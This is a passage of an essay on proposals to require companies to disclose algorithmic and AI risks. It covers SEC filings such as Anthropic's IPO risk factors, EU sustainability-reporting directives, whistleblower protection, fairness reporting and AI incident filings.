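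Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta had used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted a warning that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

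Yet Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everybody else, and called for a second prospectus. In one passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It listed the possible consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic described a danger to the public as a risk to its business, as the form requires. To answer Lu's questions, it would have to disclose any incidents so far, the people they affected, the measures it took and how often it reviews them.

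The investor's test of materiality captures enormous harms better than modest ones. By any standard, a company should list human extinction among its risk factors, since it would also harm investors. But a model that wrongly rejects a few thousand older borrowers may never cost its owner enough to matter to investors.

Anthropic had been selling access to Claude for more than three years before it published a registration statement. The law did not require one until the company wanted to sell shares to the public, even though its models were already affecting people. Companies must file regular reports with the SEC if they list on an exchange or make a registered public offering. A company with more than $10 million in assets must also file them if at least 2,000 people, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or expert investors, hold a class of its shares. Employees generally do not count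 towards those numbers if they received their shares as pay, so a very large company can stay below them.

A company that stays private and below the shareholder thresholds files no 10-K, so Lu's four topics would not apply to it, however many people use its products. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still private in June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) counted three American companies that might go public that year at more than $1 trillion each.

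## How Lu and other scholars have used the proposal

Lu has reworked the proposal twice since 2021. The 2022 Note applied it to European sustainability reports instead of American securities filings, and a later article made it part of a broader plan for regulating algorithms. Other scholars have made similar proposals, but they may not have taken the idea from Lu.

### From SEC filings to EU reports

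Applying the proposal to the EU let Lu avoid the hardest legal problem with the original version. The SEC would have to justify its rules mainly by their value to investors, but the EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014 already required large companies to report on human rights, and EU law treats privacy and data protection as fundamental rights. Lu could therefore argue in the Note that the directive covered algorithms and that regulators needed to tell companies what to report about them. The European Commission had published similar extra guidelines for climate change in 2019, but companies were free to ignore them. Lu wanted binding rules, with audited reports made public online each year.

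Lu kept the principles of comprehensible, minimum necessary and double-layered disclosure. The directive's materiality test, which covers effects on society as well as on the business, took the place of the other two principles. Lu also argued that any corporate use of AI should count as material by default. Taken literally, that would require a company to report on its spam filter, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of minimum necessary disclosure.

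The directive divided a company's report into five topics. Lu wrote algorithmic disclosures for each one and compared them with the report that Google published under the directive in 2021.

| Topic | What Lu would have companies report | What Lu found in Google's report |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | Which products use AI, how the company handles the data, and how far its revenue depends on AI | No account of the part algorithms play in the business, although Google's privacy policy says its services use them |
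| Policies and due diligence | What the board and managers do about legal problems with AI, and how staff supervise automated decisions | Changes to the privacy policy in 2018 and a set of AI principles from the same year |
| Outcomes | Whether the policies worked, including any lawsuits and what they cost | Nothing on the results of the privacy policies |
| Principal risks | The main dangers to the company and to other people, and which people they affect | No privacy risk among the principal risks |
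| Key performance indicators | Figures that outsiders can follow over time and compare between companies | No figures on AI |

The item on lawsuits comes from the American version of the proposal. Lu took it from Regulation S-K and put it under outcomes because a privacy lawsuit may be a sign that a company's privacy policy has failed.

Lu criticizes Google, a company built on algorithms, for hardly discussing them in a report on its social effects. Lu does not accuse Google of breaking the directive, which had no specific requirements for AI. One report from one company cannot show how common this was or why Google said so little. Lu suggests that companies keep quiet about their main risks because they fear regulators and bad publicity. That is plausible, but some may think a sustainability report is the wrong place to discuss software.

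Lu proposed eleven performance indicators, including the share of revenue that comes from AI, the share of decision-making that is automated, the number of internal reports from employees about possible privacy violations, and the time the company takes to respond to privacy incidents. Another is the completion rate for data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires before a company uses personal data in especially risky ways.

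None of the eleven indicators measures whether an algorithm's decisions are correct or fair. A lender's model could wrongly reject thousands of older applicants even if the lender completed every assessment and answered every complaint within a day. Some figures are also hard to interpret. Fifty internal reports in a year might mean that a company has serious problems, or that its staff feel safe reporting minor problems.

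### Whistleblowers as a check on the reports

Lu expects that some companies would fill their reports with good news. An auditor can check a report's figures but may not notice a problem the company has left out. Employees may already know about the problem, and they can see both what a system does and how managers run it.

The Note therefore pairs the reporting duty with the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law at work, including breaches of data protection rules, if they have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. They can report to their employer or directly to the authorities, and they can go to the press if nobody responds in time or if the public is in imminent danger. Employers may not dismiss or demote them for reporting a breach, even if the report reveals a trade secret.

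The reporting duty would make this protection more useful. At present, a company that leaves an embarrassing test result out of its report may not be breaking any law, so an employee who exposes the omission may have no protection. If the law required companies to publish such results, leaving them out would be a breach, and the employee would have a much better claim to protection. Lu also expects the threat of exposure to make companies more honest. But employees can only reveal what somebody at the company has found out, so if nobody has tested a model for bias, they may have nothing to report.

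### What became of the EU rules

The EU soon replaced the directive that Lu relied on with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which was still a proposal when Lu wrote the Note and became law in December 2022. Under its detailed standards, the matters companies have to consider include consumers' privacy and discrimination against consumers. The directive also requires an outside check on the report, as Lu had wanted. However, none of the standards is about algorithms, and companies can leave out most subjects they judge immaterial.

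The Commission expected the new directive to cover about 50,000 companies, more than four times as many as the old one. In 2025, the EU postponed the reporting duty for most companies that had not yet begun to report, and that December its legislators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The largest technology companies are well above those thresholds. But the directive would not cover a bank with 700 employees, as the 2014 directive would have, even if the bank uses software to decide many loan applications.

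### A smaller role for disclosure

In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, Lu (2025) no longer treats disclosure as the main remedy. The draft of September 2024 describes four kinds of algorithmic harm: loss of privacy, loss of autonomy, inequality and risks to safety. Many of these harms are too small for a victim to notice. A company that collects one more fact about someone does little damage, but an algorithm that combines a hundred such facts may reveal a great deal. Opacity makes the harms harder to detect, and weak accountability means that nobody has to correct them.

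Lu would first require companies to carry out impact assessments before they release a system and while it is in use. Companies would estimate how many people the system affects, look for effects on particular groups, consider how small harms add up, and examine less harmful alternatives. People would also have the right to refuse some uses of AI, and companies would need their consent in advance for others.

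Disclosure supports both measures, and Lu gives it three roles. It is "indicative" when a label warns children and parents about the health effects of a social media algorithm. It is "instructive" when a company tells people how it plans to use AI on them, so they can decide whether to accept it. It is "supervisory" when a company publishes a summary of its impact assessment, which lets outsiders judge how well it is dealing with the harms. Lu keeps the 2021 proposal mainly in these public summaries, and cites the earlier article when introducing them.

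Under the original framework, a company could say that it knew of no harm because it had never looked. The impact assessment would fix this by requiring the company to look first. The summaries would not depend on the SEC, and Lu does not name an agency to collect them. Lu takes Japan as a model because investors and others there have pressed companies for more non-financial information. Lu accepts that companies could still claim trade secrecy and that no disclosure rule can make an unpredictable system fully understandable.

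### Citations, and a similar proposal from Kuhn

Others besides Lu have cited the 2021 article. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on public administration in the algorithmic age, lists it among its references. This is weak evidence of influence, since scholars often cite an article for a definition or a single fact. Lu's article had 884 downloads and 3,451 abstract views on SSRN by 9 June 2026, but these figures don't measure how readers used its argument.

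Kuhn (2021), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Corporate Risk*, also wanted the SEC to update its disclosure rules for algorithms. The abstract does not mention Lu, but abstracts seldom name other scholars, so Kuhn may still have drawn on Lu's article.

Kuhn imagines a national car seller whose algorithm picks the most promising market, recommends a price and screens buyers for credit. Black borrowers get worse loan terms than equally qualified white borrowers. Their contracts bar them from suing, so they go to the press, and the company's shareholders then sue for securities fraud. Kuhn sees securities law as the last check on the company when its customers cannot go to court.

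To make that check work, Kuhn would adapt two things investors have to prove in a fraud case. One is "scienter", meaning the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This could be hard to prove if managers didn't know what their model was doing. The other is causation, the link between the false statement and the investors' losses. Kuhn would also set up a joint working group of the SEC and the US patent office. Lu's proposal relies less on lawsuits by investors and more on what customers, workers and regulators do with the information. That difference matters to the borrowers in Kuhn's example, because any damages from an investor lawsuit would go to the shareholders.

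Kuhn also argued that companies should disclose these risks without waiting for legislation. According to National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025), more than 70% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their 10-Ks, up from 12% two years earlier. But listing AI as a risk would not have helped Kuhn's borrowers unless the disclosure revealed that Black customers were getting worse terms.

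### Reporting on fairness

Lu's performance indicators leave out fairness, the subject of *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (Cambridge Law Journal, 2022). Under its proposal, companies would disclose every use of machine learning, the measures of fairness they chose, and the methods they used to reduce bias. They would also release their training data or have an independent auditor examine it. The article does not appear to cite Lu, but both cite a 2021 article by Iris Chiu and Ernest Lim on the risks companies run in adopting AI, so some of the overlap may come from shared reading.

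Companies would have to explain their choice of measure because different measures can conflict. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600. Among people who would repay their loans, 80% of women reach that score but only 70% of men. The lender lowers the men's threshold to 585 so that it approves good borrowers of both sexes at the same rate. Now a man who scores 590 gets a loan, but a woman with the same score does not. The change makes the lender's treatment of the two groups more equal, but it also means that similar individuals are treated differently. In the United States, it would also violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which does not let lenders use an applicant's sex in this way.

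The framework would have the lender publish both results and describe the adjustment, but on a "comply or explain" basis, so the lender could decline if it gave its reasons. A lender that would be admitting wrongdoing by disclosing has an incentive to give reasons instead. Lu's rules would be binding, although the lender's lawyers would presumably be just as worried about them.

The article applies the framework to two real cases. In the first, the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Goldman Sachs had given him an Apple Card credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined nearly 400,000 applications and found no unlawful discrimination. It explained that couples who share their finances can still have different credit records, for instance because only one of them is named on the mortgage. Customers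 could have understood this much sooner if Goldman Sachs had published the list of factors its model used, so disclosure can be useful even when the use of an algorithm is legal.

In the second case, police in Michigan wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software from the company Dataworks Plus matched him to a shoplifter. The company's general manager said it had not formally measured the software's accuracy or bias. A federal study the year before had tested more than a hundred such systems, including ones from the two firms that supplied Dataworks, and found that they were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American and Asian faces than white ones. A duty to publish error rates for each group would have forced the company to obtain those figures, and Detroit's civilian oversight board could have used them to judge whether the police should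 have the software.

Even good figures go out of date. The article acknowledges that an annual report shows how a model performed when the company tested it, and that the people the model is used to assess may change before the next report.

### Incidents and private companies

Strauss and colleagues, whose brief does not cite Lu, would add AI incidents to Form 8-K to cover some of these changes between annual reports. A company would file when an AI problem meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and a product that suddenly loses the outside company's model it depends on. Changing a model would not by itself require a filing.

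They also want companies to watch for warning signs, such as a sudden change in how often a lender rejects applicants or a chatbot produces harmful answers. These signs would prompt the company to consider whether it had something to report. That could catch a model that began to reject older applicants, but would probably miss one that had always done so, since nothing would have changed.

Outsiders would also learn little from incident reports about how the biggest companies use AI from day to day. From November 2022 to September 2025, Amazon filed only 14 Form 8-Ks about AI, and Microsoft filed ten. This is one reason Strauss and colleagues also want a standing section on AI in the 10-K. They want companies to label its main facts with standard computer-readable tags, so outsiders could compare thousands of filings at once. Lu also wanted comparable figures, and tags would make them much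 easier to use.

Strauss and colleagues go further on private companies than Lu did in 2021. The SEC currently counts a special purpose vehicle, a company through which investors pool their money to hold a single investment, as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind it and exclude fewer employees from the shareholder total. They also suggest requiring a company to register with the SEC once it has raised, for example, $1 billion privately or has 250 shareholders.

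When the brief came out in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. Anthropic has since filed to go public without any such change in the law, and in November 2026 it was planning to raise the price of the offering, according to a headline collected by Columbia Law School. Public companies must file Form 8-K, but the form has no item for AI incidents.
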